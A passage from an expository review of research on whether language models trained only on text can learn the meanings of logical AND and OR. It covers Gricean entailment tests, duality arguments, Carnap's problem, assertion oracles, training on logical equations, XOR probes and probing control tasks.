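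For OR, the probability of "a ∨ b" followed by "a" is ¼ × (1/25 + 1/9) = 0.038, while the probability of "a ∨ b" twice is ¼ × (1/25 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.066. The extra 1/9 comes from the world where only b is true. Because the two probabilities differ, the test correctly shows that a ∨ b doesn't entail a. It also correctly shows that a entails a ∨ b but not a ∧ b, since "a" followed by "a ∨ b" has the same probability as "a" twice (0.038), while "a" followed by "a ∧ b" has a probability of only 0.010.

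So we can use string probabilities alone to identify ∧ as the operator whose sentences entail each of their parts, and ∨ as the operator whose sentences follow from either part alone. This goes further than sorting the symbols into two groups, but it requires knowing how the speakers choose their sentences.

Nobody talks like a uniformly truthful speaker, and Merrill and colleagues offer a more realistic one, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people try to be informative without saying too much. A Gricean speaker in world w produces a text z with probability

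p(z | w) ∝ exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

Here c(z) is the cost of the text, such as its length, and I(z; w) is the information the text gives a listener about the world, measured by the increase in the log probability the listener assigns to w. The number α sets the weight of information relative to cost. The listener must fully absorb each sentence, so a sentence that already follows from the earlier text adds no information.

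For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x END) = p(yy) / p(y END)

where END is the symbol that ends the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information and only its cost counts against it. The right side makes the same comparison for saying y a second time, which never adds information, so the two sides agree.

Merrill and colleagues later added an erratum, because the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x. In most worlds where x is true, y is then false and speakers won't say it. In the few where y is true, they are eager to say it because it is very informative. These two effects can cancel out, so the Gricean test can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment. This is a serious error for a test of meaning, but Merrill and colleagues expect it only for rare pairs of sentences.

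They also tried the test on simulated text. The artificial language had three worlds and seven expressions, one for each non-empty set of worlds, and the training sets ranged from two texts to ten million. They compared raw text frequencies with a trigram model, which predicts each expression from the previous two. Over about 1.1 million pairs, the two sides of the equation were much closer for entailing pairs than for other pairs, and the trigram model did better. This supports the mathematics, but under very favorable conditions. The simulation used no neural network, and the language had no words for AND or OR, since putting expressions next to each other served as conjunction.

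### How much text the test needs

The theorems assume exact probabilities, whereas a real corpus provides only estimates. Merrill and colleagues calculate how many sentences would guarantee a good estimate if one simply counted texts. Their bound comes to

n = 128 × 21^(k+1) / (δ ε²)

where k is the number of words per sentence, δ the accepted chance of failure and ε the accepted error in the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The 21 comes from a perplexity of about 20 per word, an estimate based on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They also assume that the two sentences are true together half the time. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, sentences of four words need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Sentences of ten words need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much.

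These numbers could be too high or too low. Under the assumptions, the formula gives an amount of text that is certain to be enough, though less might do. But an error of 1 is large. In the tiny language above, the logarithms of 0.066 and 0.038 differ by only 0.55, so an error of 1 could hide the fact that a ∨ b doesn't entail a. Halving the error takes four times as much text.

A language model might get around the shortage by estimating the probability of texts it has never seen. Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of the time did this well enough. The Gricean test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is very rare in ordinary text, so a model can get its probability badly wrong while barely affecting its training loss.

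### The test on real language models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, put the Gricean test to real models. They took the smallest and largest public versions of six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, and used each model's probabilities to compute

score = log p(xy) − log p(x END) − log p(yy) + log p(y END)

In theory, entailing pairs should score about zero and other pairs should usually score higher. After "I have two cats", a speaker who avoids redundancy won't add "I have a cat".

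The scores predicted entailment clearly better than chance on four broad collections of English sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction, with entailing pairs tending to score higher than the others. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better. Removing contradictory pairs from the comparison did not change the direction.

Their explanation is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. They searched passages from books, news, reviews and other sources for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. The share ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. They estimated that a Gricean speaker would produce about one such sentence in 100,000. Many of the sentences they found were repetitions for emphasis, and others summarised or concluded an argument.

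To account for repetition, Merrill and colleagues derived a corrected test for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but it came out reversed as well. A better candidate is a speaker who needs less effort to state a conclusion after giving a good explanation for it. This could reverse the test, though the account is still a sketch. The researchers also accept that the models may have systematically misestimated the probabilities, in which case the reversal would be little evidence about human speakers.

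AND and OR were an exception. The researchers built 1,800 pairs from a template in which "I saw James" comes first and the second sentence is either "I saw James or Olivia", which follows from the first, or "I saw James and Olivia", which doesn't. On these pairs, the original test worked better than the reversed one.

This is only weak evidence that the theory holds for "and" and "or". In every pair, the entailed sentence contains "or" and the other contains "and", so any general difference in how a model treats the two words would look like sensitivity to entailment. For example, "I saw James or Olivia" is unusual in any context, since people normally know whom they saw. The last two terms of the score should correct for this, but the researchers point out that Transformers tend to copy text and so may overestimate p(yy). In discussing a different analysis, they also warn that their template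 sentences contain cues of this kind.

A fairer comparison would vary the operator in the first sentence and keep the second fixed. For example, "I saw James" follows from "I saw James and Olivia" but not from "I saw James or Olivia".

The change of direction also weakens the method, which in theory can identify entailment from text without any labels. In practice, researchers need labelled examples to learn which direction of the test result indicates entailment for a given type of sentence.

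### Speakers who say only false things

Even with perfect probabilities and a perfect theory of how speakers choose among truths, text alone does not settle whether ∧ means AND or OR. Suppose a corpus comes from speakers who say only what is true. We can reinterpret their language so that ∧ means OR, ∨ means AND, and each variable means the opposite of what it did, while ¬ still means NOT. By duality, every sentence then has the opposite truth value in every world, so the same speakers say only what is false.

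For example, let a mean "it is raining" and b mean "it is cold". A truthful speaker says "a ∧ b" when it is raining and cold. On the new interpretation, the same string means "it is not raining or it is not cold", which is false exactly when it is raining and cold. The corpus could therefore come from truthful speakers using the usual operators, or from speakers who say only false things with AND and OR exchanged. Both explanations give every text the same probability, so collecting more text cannot distinguish them.

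The entailment test can't distinguish the two stories either. On the second story, p(xy) = p(xx) holds exactly when y entails x, so a learner who trusted the test would get every entailment backwards. Explicit Grounding doesn't help. Suppose speakers write "a T" when it is raining. On the second story, a means "it is not raining", so they are saying something false, but that story already has speakers saying false things.

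Assuming that people mostly say what they believe doesn't help a network trained to predict text choose between the two stories, because both lead to the same predictions and therefore the same training loss. An interpreter can bring in that assumption and reject the second story as absurd. People do mostly say what they believe, and the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we couldn't interpret anyone's speech without assuming that they are largely right. The 2022 theorems rest on a similar assumption, which seems reasonable. Merrill and colleagues note another in work on code, that programmers are more likely to write true assertions than false ones.

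This also limits the most general result in the 2022 paper. Merrill and colleagues prove that a relation such as entailment can be recovered from text probabilities as long as any two languages that differ in that relation assign different probabilities to some text. They consider this condition very weak, because meaning surely influences what people say, and conclude that an ideal language model fully encodes all such relations. But the proof gives no method for recovering them, and it holds fixed the rule by which speakers choose their words. If we don't know whether the speakers are truthful or perverse, two languages with opposite entailments can produce identical text.

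### Carnap's problem

Suppose speakers are truthful and a learner knows every classical entailment. Rudolf Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that the learner could then fill in the truth table for AND but not for OR.

Three entailments determine all four rows of the truth table for AND. Since a ∧ b entails a, it must be false whenever a is false. Since it entails b, it must also be false whenever b is false. And since a and b together entail a ∧ b, it must be true when both are true.

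For OR, a entails a ∨ b, and b does too. So a ∨ b is true whenever at least one part is true, which covers three rows of the table. In the fourth row, both parts are false and a ∨ b is false, but no entailment forces this. Even the entailment from ¬a and ¬b to ¬(a ∨ b) isn't enough, because entailment also leaves the table of NOT incomplete. It stops a and ¬a from both being true, unless every sentence is true, but it doesn't stop them from both being false.

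For example, someone tosses a coin and covers it, and we read "true" as "known to be true" and "false" as "not known to be true". This reading respects every classical entailment, because a perfect reasoner who knows the premises of a valid argument also knows its conclusion. AND behaves normally, since a ∧ b is known exactly when a and b are both known. OR doesn't, because we know the coin shows heads or tails but not which. If a is "heads" and b is "tails", a ∨ b is "true" while a and b are both "false".

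Carnap's own solution was to allow entailments with several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. Then a ∨ b entails the pair a, b, which determines the missing row of the truth table. Critics object that "at least one" is OR again, so a learner would need the concept of OR before using the rule.

Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt have instead defended rules for denying sentences alongside rules for asserting them. Someone who denies a and denies b must also deny a ∨ b, which again completes the truth table for ∨. For a model trained on text to use this rule, the text must contain denials that the model can distinguish from sentences beginning with ¬. The F marks in Explicit Grounding could serve as denials of single variables, but only for a learner that already treated them as denials.

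Another option is to restrict the interpretations by assuming that the truth value of a ∨ b depends only on the truth values of a and b. If a is false, then a ∨ a must be false, because a ∨ a entails a. Under the assumption, a ∨ b must then be false whenever a and b are both false. The coin example violates the assumption because "heads or tails" is known and "heads or heads" isn't, although all the parts are unknown. Denis Bonnay and Dag Westerståhl defend a reply of this kind, based on the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts.

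This last reply seems the best one for propositional logic, where truth tables are part of the definition of the language. But it leaves open whether a particular network treats ∨ as depending only on the truth values of its parts. That has to be tested, and a list of the entailments the network gets right won't establish it.

Merrill and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2022 paper by assuming that each speaker's beliefs settle every question, so nobody believes "heads or tails" without believing one of the two. Real speakers often do, and this is one of the main reasons for having a word like "or". Text from undecided speakers might even help a learner, because text probabilities contain more than a list of entailments. An undecided but truthful speaker could keep saying "a ∨ b" but would never say "a" or "b" alone, and in long texts this would distinguish them from a speaker who believed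 one of the two.

### A claim that language models cannot learn "every"

The arguments so far concern what the text contains, but Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) make one about the learner. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, they argue that a language model can't learn the meaning of "every" over infinitely many objects, and therefore can't learn entailment as formal semantics defines it, since that definition refers to every possible structure.

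They represent a situation as a string such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue" and ask whether a model can learn to pick out the strings in which every object is blue. By their definition, the model succeeds if, after a finite amount of training, there is a threshold such that the probability it gives a string under the hypothesis "every" is above the threshold exactly when all the objects in the string are blue. They prove that success is impossible under either of two assumptions.

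The first assumption, which they call non-degeneracy, is that the probability of a string keeps falling as the string gets longer, eventually dropping below any threshold. They argue that this holds for any model that computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The second assumption is that the model starts with no bias toward any hypothesis. Many rivals to "every" agree with it on all the strings seen in training but differ on longer ones, and the training data don't favor "every" over these rivals.

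The first version of the argument seems to depend heavily on how success is defined. If a model gives "is blue" a probability of 0.99 for each new object, the probability of the whole string falls below one half after 69 objects. But that is little evidence of whether the model could answer "is everything blue?" A machine with two states can answer this for a list of any finite length. It starts in "yes" and switches permanently to "no" at the first object that isn't blue.

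The second version is harder to dismiss, because no finite set of examples rules out every rival hypothesis. But it would apply to any learner with no bias among the patterns that fit its data, and real networks do have such biases. Asher and colleagues call their assumptions "rather mild", but also write that they don't know how well their claims would hold up under different ones. They accept that a model can learn concepts determined by a finite set of finite strings, and they suggest that this covers many ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives well enough.

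AND and OR fall on the learnable side of this line. Asher and colleagues point out that over a finite domain, "every" and "some" reduce to Boolean functions. With two objects, "every object is blue" means "a₁ is blue AND a₂ is blue", and "some object is blue" means the same sentence with OR in place of AND. The truth tables for AND and OR have only four rows each, and whether one propositional formula entails another depends on finitely many assignments of truth values. The impossibility claim would apply to AND and OR only if we required correct answers for formulas of unlimited length.

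Their small experiments come closer to the conjunction-disjunction problem than the theory does. They gave BERT-large, a language model from 2018, descriptions of two objects and asked whether both had a certain colour. It answered all five examples correctly when the answer was yes and all five wrongly when one object had a different colour. RoBERTa-large, a similar model, was right on all nine lists where the answer was yes, but on only 4 of 53 lists with one odd object, and on none with five or more objects. (Asher and colleagues also describe mistakes by ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 in January 2023, which they call anecdotal.)

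A model that computed OR where the question called for AND would answer "yes" in all of these cases, and so would a model that always answered "yes". Telling the two apart would have required lists in which no object had the colour in question.

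## Models trained on equations between formulas

Some texts state outright that two expressions have the same value, as unit tests do with lines such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzed what a learner could get from an unlimited number of such statements. Wu and colleagues then trained networks on such statements in propositional logic, and the networks learned to evaluate new formulas almost perfectly.

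### The assertion oracle

Merrill and colleagues replace unit tests with an imaginary oracle, a device that always answers one kind of question correctly. The learner submits two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, which is the text on either side of them. The oracle answers 1 if the expressions have the same denotation in that context and 0 if they don't, without revealing the denotation itself. A denotation is a value, such as 8 for "2+6" or a truth value for a formula.

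To emulate the meaning of a language, a learner needs two programs. The first, μ, can question the oracle, and it turns each expression into some representation. The second, δ, has no access to the oracle. It takes two representations and a context, and it has to decide correctly every time whether the expressions match:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

The same two programs must work for every language in some class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which of them it faces.

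A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same denotation in every context where it is valid. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, but Python isn't, because the variable x can be 2 in one program and 5 in the next. Strong transparency is a property of a language, whereas Traylor and colleagues' semantic transparency concerns how much a model learns from a corpus.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate any strongly transparent language. To represent an expression e, μ goes through all strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one has the same denotation as e, and returns the position of the first match. The search always ends because it reaches e itself if nothing earlier matches. Expressions with the same denotation get the same number, so δ only has to check whether two numbers are equal.

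Suppose we apply this method to formulas built from T and F, with F earlier in the order than T. Every false formula then gets the number of F, and every true one the number of T. The formulas (T ∧ F) and (F ∨ F) therefore have the same representation, which doesn't record their operators. The learner needs no knowledge of AND or OR, because it can query the oracle about the very formula it has to represent. The theorem shows that the oracle's answers contain enough information, but not that a learner would work out what ∧ does. A trained network has a harder task, because it can't query an oracle about a new formula.

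### When no finite number of questions is enough

Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a family of languages made of short Python programs. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether n < M. The number n is written out in the program, while M stands for a number m, possibly infinite, that is fixed for the whole language but unknown to the learner. The learner has to determine in which programs leq() has the same value as True.

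If m is infinite, the oracle always answers yes. The learner has to stop querying the oracle at some point, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if m were 1,001, so it builds the same representations for both languages. At n = 1,001, leq() is true if m is infinite and false if m is 1,001, so δ must be wrong about one of the languages.

This result depends on n having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m by binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question. For a maximum of one million, about 20 questions are enough. Their definition of emulation also allows no mistakes. They don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to emulate than code.

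Propositional logic over T and F is strongly transparent, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. With variables, whether the language is strongly transparent depends on what we count as a denotation. If p always stands for "it is raining", its denotation can be that condition, which is the same everywhere. But if the denotation of p is its truth value, the Explicit Grounding corpus of the 2021 experiment isn't strongly transparent, because p can be true in one line and false in the next.

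### Equations as training text

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could learn from assertions in practice. Their grammar has no variables:

S → (e ∧ e) | (e ∨ e) | (¬e)

e → (e ∧ e) | (e ∨ e) | (¬e) | T | F

Every sentence (S) is therefore true or false. For instance, (((¬T) ∨ F) ∨ (¬T)) is false. A training string consists of two sentences with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign, such as (T ∧ F)=(F ∨ F). Because T and F can't be sentences on their own, the corpus never contains a string like (T ∧ F)=F, which would directly state the truth value of (T ∧ F).

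The researchers trained two networks from scratch on 819.2 million such strings, which averaged about 49 tokens. The autoregressive network, which predicts each token from the ones before it, has the design of GPT-2-small and 86.8 million weights. The masked network, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, has the design of RoBERTa-base and 87.0 million weights. None of the test strings appeared in training.

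The first test used a probe to decide whether two sentences had the same truth value. The network processed each sentence separately. For the autoregressive network, the probe used the hidden state at the last token. For the masked network, it used an average over all positions and a weighted mix of layers. The probe was a bilinear classifier, which multiplied each number in one sentence's vector by each number in the other's and took a weighted sum of the products. It learned the weights from a million labelled pairs. A second version, the attention probe, also learned which positions in the sentence to draw on.

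The second test used the network's own predictions instead of a probe. The researchers gave the network a sentence, an equals sign and a short formula with a blank, such as (T ∧ _), and compared the probabilities it assigned to T and F in the blank. This formula has the same truth value as whatever fills the blank, so the right filler is T after a true sentence and F after a false one. They also used (F ∨ _), (_ ∧ T) and (_ ∨ F), which work the same way, and (¬_), which needs the opposite filler.

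| Test | Autoregressive network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8% | 50.1% |
| Attention probe | 100.0% | 63.8% |
| Filling the blank | 97.0% | 95.4% |

Probes on networks with random weights scored 50 per cent on every test, the same as guessing. The probes therefore didn't learn to evaluate formulas by themselves, despite having a million labelled examples.

These are good results for the conjunction-disjunction problem, because it is hard to see how a network could score close to 100 per cent on new sentences without treating ∧ and ∨ differently somewhere in its computation.

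But neither test isolates ∧ and ∨. Wherever the grammar allows all five options, the program picks ¬ with probability 0.44 and ∧ and ∨ with probability 0.06 each, so evaluating a sentence consists in large part of keeping track of negations. A more direct test would change a single ∧ to ∨ in a long sentence and check whether the network's answer changes exactly when the truth value does.

Wu and colleagues report that the autoregressive network averaged 97.0 across the five formulas when filling the blank, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Since no score can exceed 100, an average that high with so large a spread is possible only if four of the scores were nearly perfect and the fifth was about 85. Wu and colleagues don't say which formula scored lowest. A low score on (¬_) would matter less here than a low score on a formula that contains ∧ or ∨.

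### A failed probe and a correct answer

The masked network filled the blank correctly 95.4 per cent of the time, but the simple probe did no better than guessing on its hidden states. The network had learned something about truth values that this probe did not detect.

One explanation is that the hidden states contained the truth value in a form that the simple probe couldn't use. When the researchers added more linear layers to the attention probe, its accuracy rose from 63.8 to 83.4 per cent, while the score for a random network stayed at chance.

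The two tests also involve different computations. For the probe, the network processed each sentence alone. For the other test, it processed the sentence together with a blank, and it may have done part of the evaluation only because there was a blank to fill. If so, even a perfect probe could miss some of what the network can do, because the relevant state wouldn't exist when the network processed the sentence alone.

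Whichever explanation is right, a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier couldn't find a distinction in one set of vectors, so the network may still represent it.

### Why the corpus needed copies

The networks did this well only after Wu and colleagues changed the corpus. At first, they randomly paired sentences with the same truth value, and the simple probe scored at chance on the autoregressive network. They then added two kinds of string. For every a=b, they could also include b=a (symmetry), as well as a=a and b=b (reflexivity).

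| | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Without reversed strings | 50.5% | 92.7% |
| With reversed strings | 50.3% | 98.8% |

Reversed strings alone made no difference, but copies did. Wu and colleagues think this is because copies make the meaning of the equals sign easier to learn.

The original corpus already contained the necessary evidence, since the two sides of every string had the same truth value, but this evidence was very weak. The program picked AND as often as OR and T as often as F, so by duality a sentence was as likely to be true as false. Knowing the truth value of the left side therefore rules out half of the possible right sides, which provides one bit of information. The right side is about 49 tokens long, and a network can predict most of its structure equally well without evaluating anything.

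When the right side is a copy of the left, the left side determines every token on the right, so relating the two sides greatly lowers the training loss. This may train the network to compare the two sides, after which it can pick up the weaker signal from truth values, but that is only a guess. It is still surprising that copies help so much, because a network can copy a sentence without computing whether it is true. Researchers could test this by joining the copies with a different symbol, say a#a, and keeping = for pairs of different sentences. If the network still learned to evaluate formulas, the benefit would come from practice at copying and not from learning more about what the equals sign means.

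The scores in this table come from the simple probe, which also failed on the masked network when that network could give the right answers. Wu and colleagues don't report the fill-in test for the corpora without copies. Those networks may therefore have learned more than the probe could detect.

Ordinary text doesn't come with such guarantees. Wu and colleagues note that a corpus containing "Corgis are the cutest dogs" won't reliably also contain "Corgis are Corgis". They leave open whether a network could learn from a corpus where only a small share of the strings, such as 1 per cent, had this extra support.

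### A language whose constants change their meaning

To test whether strong transparency matters, Wu and colleagues kept the grammar and changed the meaning of some sentences. In the new language, (¬T) also turns every T in the expression it is joined to into F, and (¬F) turns every F there into T. For example, ((¬T) ∨ T) is normally true, but in the new language it is false because the second T counts as F. T no longer has the same denotation everywhere, so the language isn't strongly transparent.

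The masked network fell to chance on all three tests. The autoregressive network did worse than before but stayed well above chance, scoring 79.9 per cent on the simple probe, 82.5 per cent on the attention probe and 91.1 per cent on filling in the blank.

The last two averages make the decline look more general than it was. One of the five training runs of the attention probe failed and scored around 50 per cent, so the other four averaged about 91. For filling the blank, the standard deviation was 19.9 points, which again is only possible if four formulas had nearly perfect scores and one scored about 55. The autoregressive network could therefore evaluate sentences in the new language very well in most of the formats tested.

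Wu and colleagues conclude that strong transparency is important for learning meaning. The experiment supports this for the masked network, but the new language is also more complicated. To evaluate a sentence, a network has to find each (¬T) and (¬F) and work out which part of the sentence it affects before applying the usual rules. A strongly transparent language with an equally complicated rule might be just as hard to learn. The 2021 theorems also leave open whether a learner can emulate a particular language that isn't strongly transparent.

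Wu and colleagues also studied English sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", which can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, even though Gagarin was the first person in space. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large performed at chance when such clauses were combined with others whose truth doesn't change when one expression is replaced by another for the same person or thing. A failed probe is no more conclusive here than it was for the masked network.

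### What the equations leave open

The duality argument is stronger for this corpus than for ordinary assertions. On the usual reading, both sides of (T ∧ F)=(F ∨ F) are false. If we instead read T as false, F as true, ∧ as OR and ∨ as AND, the left side becomes "false or true" and the right side becomes "true and true", so both are true and the equation is still correct. The same holds for every equation in the corpus.

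With ordinary assertions, the speakers said only false things under the exchanged reading, so an interpreter could reject it by assuming that people are mostly truthful. That assumption doesn't help here, because the equations are correct on both readings. Frequencies don't help either. AND and OR are equally likely in the grammar, as are T and F, so exchanging both pairs of symbols throughout the corpus would produce an equally probable corpus.

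The equations determine how the operators relate to T and F. For example, the corpus can contain (¬(T ∧ F))=(¬F) but not (¬(T ∧ F))=(¬T), so (T ∧ F) must behave like F. Likewise, (T ∨ F) must behave like T. If we swapped ∧ and ∨ but left T and F alone, many equations would become incorrect. A network can therefore learn that ∧ yields T only when both parts are T, and that ∨ yields F only when both parts are F. This is the whole truth table for each operator, except that nothing in the equations identifies T as the token for truth.

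The fill-in test can't supply the missing fact, because the right fillers are the same on both readings. Even if a network scored 100 per cent, the only reason to say that it treats T as true would be the researchers' choice of letters. Merrill and colleagues' definition of emulation doesn't depend on this fact, since it requires only that representations match when denotations match. Emulating meaning in their sense therefore requires a little less than representing truth conditions.

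A corpus that also listed true sentences by themselves could provide a clue. It would contain (T ∨ F) but not (T ∧ F), and the assumption that speakers are truthful would again favour the usual reading. The corpus could also use entailment instead of equality. Entailment has a direction, because a false sentence entails a true one but not the reverse, but a learner would still have to know that the relation was entailment and not its converse. Merrill and colleagues extend their theorem to oracles for other relations, including entailment, though the representations then grow exponentially with the length of the expression.

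### Comparison with the 2021 experiment

Traylor and colleagues say their test of whether synonyms cluster is related to Merrill and colleagues' work on emulation. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so they are not a failure and a success at the same task.

| | Traylor and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 5,000 variables, five symbols per operator | T and F, one symbol per operator |
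| Training text | 100,000 formulas | 819.2 million equations |
| Weights | 192,000 to 545,000 | about 87 million |
| Clue to meaning | Which formulas a speaker produces, with truth values in one corpus | Which formulas have the same truth value |
| What the test examined | Embeddings of the operators | Hidden states for whole sentences, and outputs |

Wu and colleagues used about 8,000 times as many training strings as Traylor and colleagues, and at least 160 times as many weights. Traylor and colleagues' scores hardly changed between 20,000 and 500,000 sentences, but Wu and colleagues' corpus was some 1,600 times larger than even the larger of these. Adding weights alone would probably not have helped, since Traylor and colleagues found that larger networks soon overfitted their data. Size doesn't seem to have been enough for Wu and colleagues either, since the simple probe found nothing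 in a network with 87 million weights when the corpus had no copies.

The filter used to build the Truthfulness corpus provides only weak evidence of the difference between AND and OR. The equations provide stronger evidence, because replacing one operator often changes which sentences can appear on the other side.

The 2021 nearest-neighbour test required synonyms to have similar embeddings, whereas Wu and colleagues tested what the network had computed after processing a whole sentence. Their networks have only one embedding for ∧ and one for ∨, so there are no synonyms to compare. A network whose synonyms have dissimilar embeddings could pass Wu and colleagues' tests but fail the nearest-neighbour test.

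The two results are therefore compatible. To find out which difference matters, researchers could keep the 2021 grammar, including the synonyms, and add a corpus of equations between logically equivalent formulas, with copies. They could then train small and large networks on small and large versions of both this corpus and the Truthfulness corpus, and apply the same tests to every network's embeddings and hidden states.

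If small networks separated AND from OR after training on a small corpus of equations, the training signal would be the main explanation. If only large networks with a large corpus did so, and did so with truthful formulas too, scale would be the better explanation. If the hidden states separated the operators but the embeddings didn't, the 2021 test examined the wrong part of the network. This last possibility is the easiest to check, because Traylor and colleagues have published their code and their networks took only about five hours to train.

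## What a probe can show about an operator

A linear probe can recover the results of AND and OR from a network that has computed neither. Suppose a network's hidden state stores the truth values of p and q in separate coordinates, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe can compute either result from those two coordinates, even if the network has never read an operator.

| p | q | p + q | AND: is the sum above 1.5? | OR: is the sum above 0.5? | XOR: is exactly one true? |
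|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Here the probes for AND and OR use the same sum and differ only in the threshold, which comes from training the probe, not from the network. Two perfect scores would therefore show only that the state stores p and q.

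XOR, the "exclusive or", is different because its true cases lie between its false cases, and no choice of weights lets a linear probe separate them. Accepting both mixed rows requires each weight to be above the threshold c, and rejecting the bottom row requires c to be at least zero. The two weights then add up to more than 2c, which is at least c, so the probe wrongly accepts the top row as well. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four rows right, which a probe for OR already does.

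This suggests a way to make a test of AND and OR harder to pass. A linear probe can evaluate "p ∧ q" and "p ∨ q" from three coordinates, one each for p, q and the operator. If half the sentences start with a negation, as in ¬(p ∧ q), and the negation has its own coordinate, the best linear probe gets 12 of the 16 combinations right. A score well above 75 per cent would show that the network had combined the values in some nonlinear way.

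### XOR probes in language models

Even a successful XOR probe may show little about a model. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks set out to show that linear probes can't recover arbitrary XORs from language models, but found that they often can. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy". He trained probes on the hidden state of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

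A linear probe classified the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still recover the speaker and the presence of "not" separately, but the XOR probe did not exceed 75 per cent accuracy. The nonlinear step needed to compute the XOR therefore seems to come from what the model learned, not from the probe or the architecture alone.

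Marks and his commenters offered several explanations:

- The model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because the same attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions) carry both. A probe can detect a small but systematic difference of this kind.
- The model may compute other features for good reasons, and many of these may correlate weakly with the XOR. A probe could add up the weak signals. Marks put the most weight on this explanation, though he found it somewhat surprising too.
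- XOR with "not" may be useful after all, since negation reverses the truth value of a statement.
- Early layers may compute many combinations before the model has determined which ones it needs.

One commenter used small networks with random weights to test whether XORs arise by accident. The XORs arose when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not otherwise.

These were informal experiments, and the result may not generalize. Another commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got above 90 per cent on the separate features but at most 75 per cent on their XOR, a score that a probe that had learned only OR could also reach. Marks's original split between training and test data was also flawed, because the two parts of a small balanced dataset were not independent. But that flaw pushes scores below 50 per cent when the model doesn't represent the feature, so it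 can't easily explain near-perfect scores.

If a model's state contains p, q and their XOR, x, as linear features, then AND is (p + q − x)/2 and OR is (p + q + x)/2. Every other truth function of p and q is also linear in these three features. A probe could therefore decode an operator that appears nowhere in the text and does not affect the model's answer.

### What the controls rule out

Researchers use control experiments to separate what a network represents from what a probe learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

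They applied the method to parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The second probe was practically no better at the real task, but it could memorise most of the random labels, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

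Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

This control doesn't work for a language with one symbol for AND and one for OR. If a researcher randomly gives each symbol one of two labels, both get the same label half the time. The rest of the time, the control task is the real task or the real task with its labels swapped. Five synonyms per operator, as in Traylor and colleagues' experiment, allow a better test. A researcher could train the probe on four symbols for each operator and test it on the fifth, whose label it can't have memorised.

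Other researchers have objected to the method itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The ideal model for the control therefore only memorises, so the control is a poor match for a task that depends on context. The truth value of a formula depends on context even more than a word's part of speech does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the control measures the model's vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that a probe has to memorise take many bits, even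 if the probe eventually predicts them perfectly.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states lead to a successful answer, but a probe could do quite well using only a state's position in the text. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

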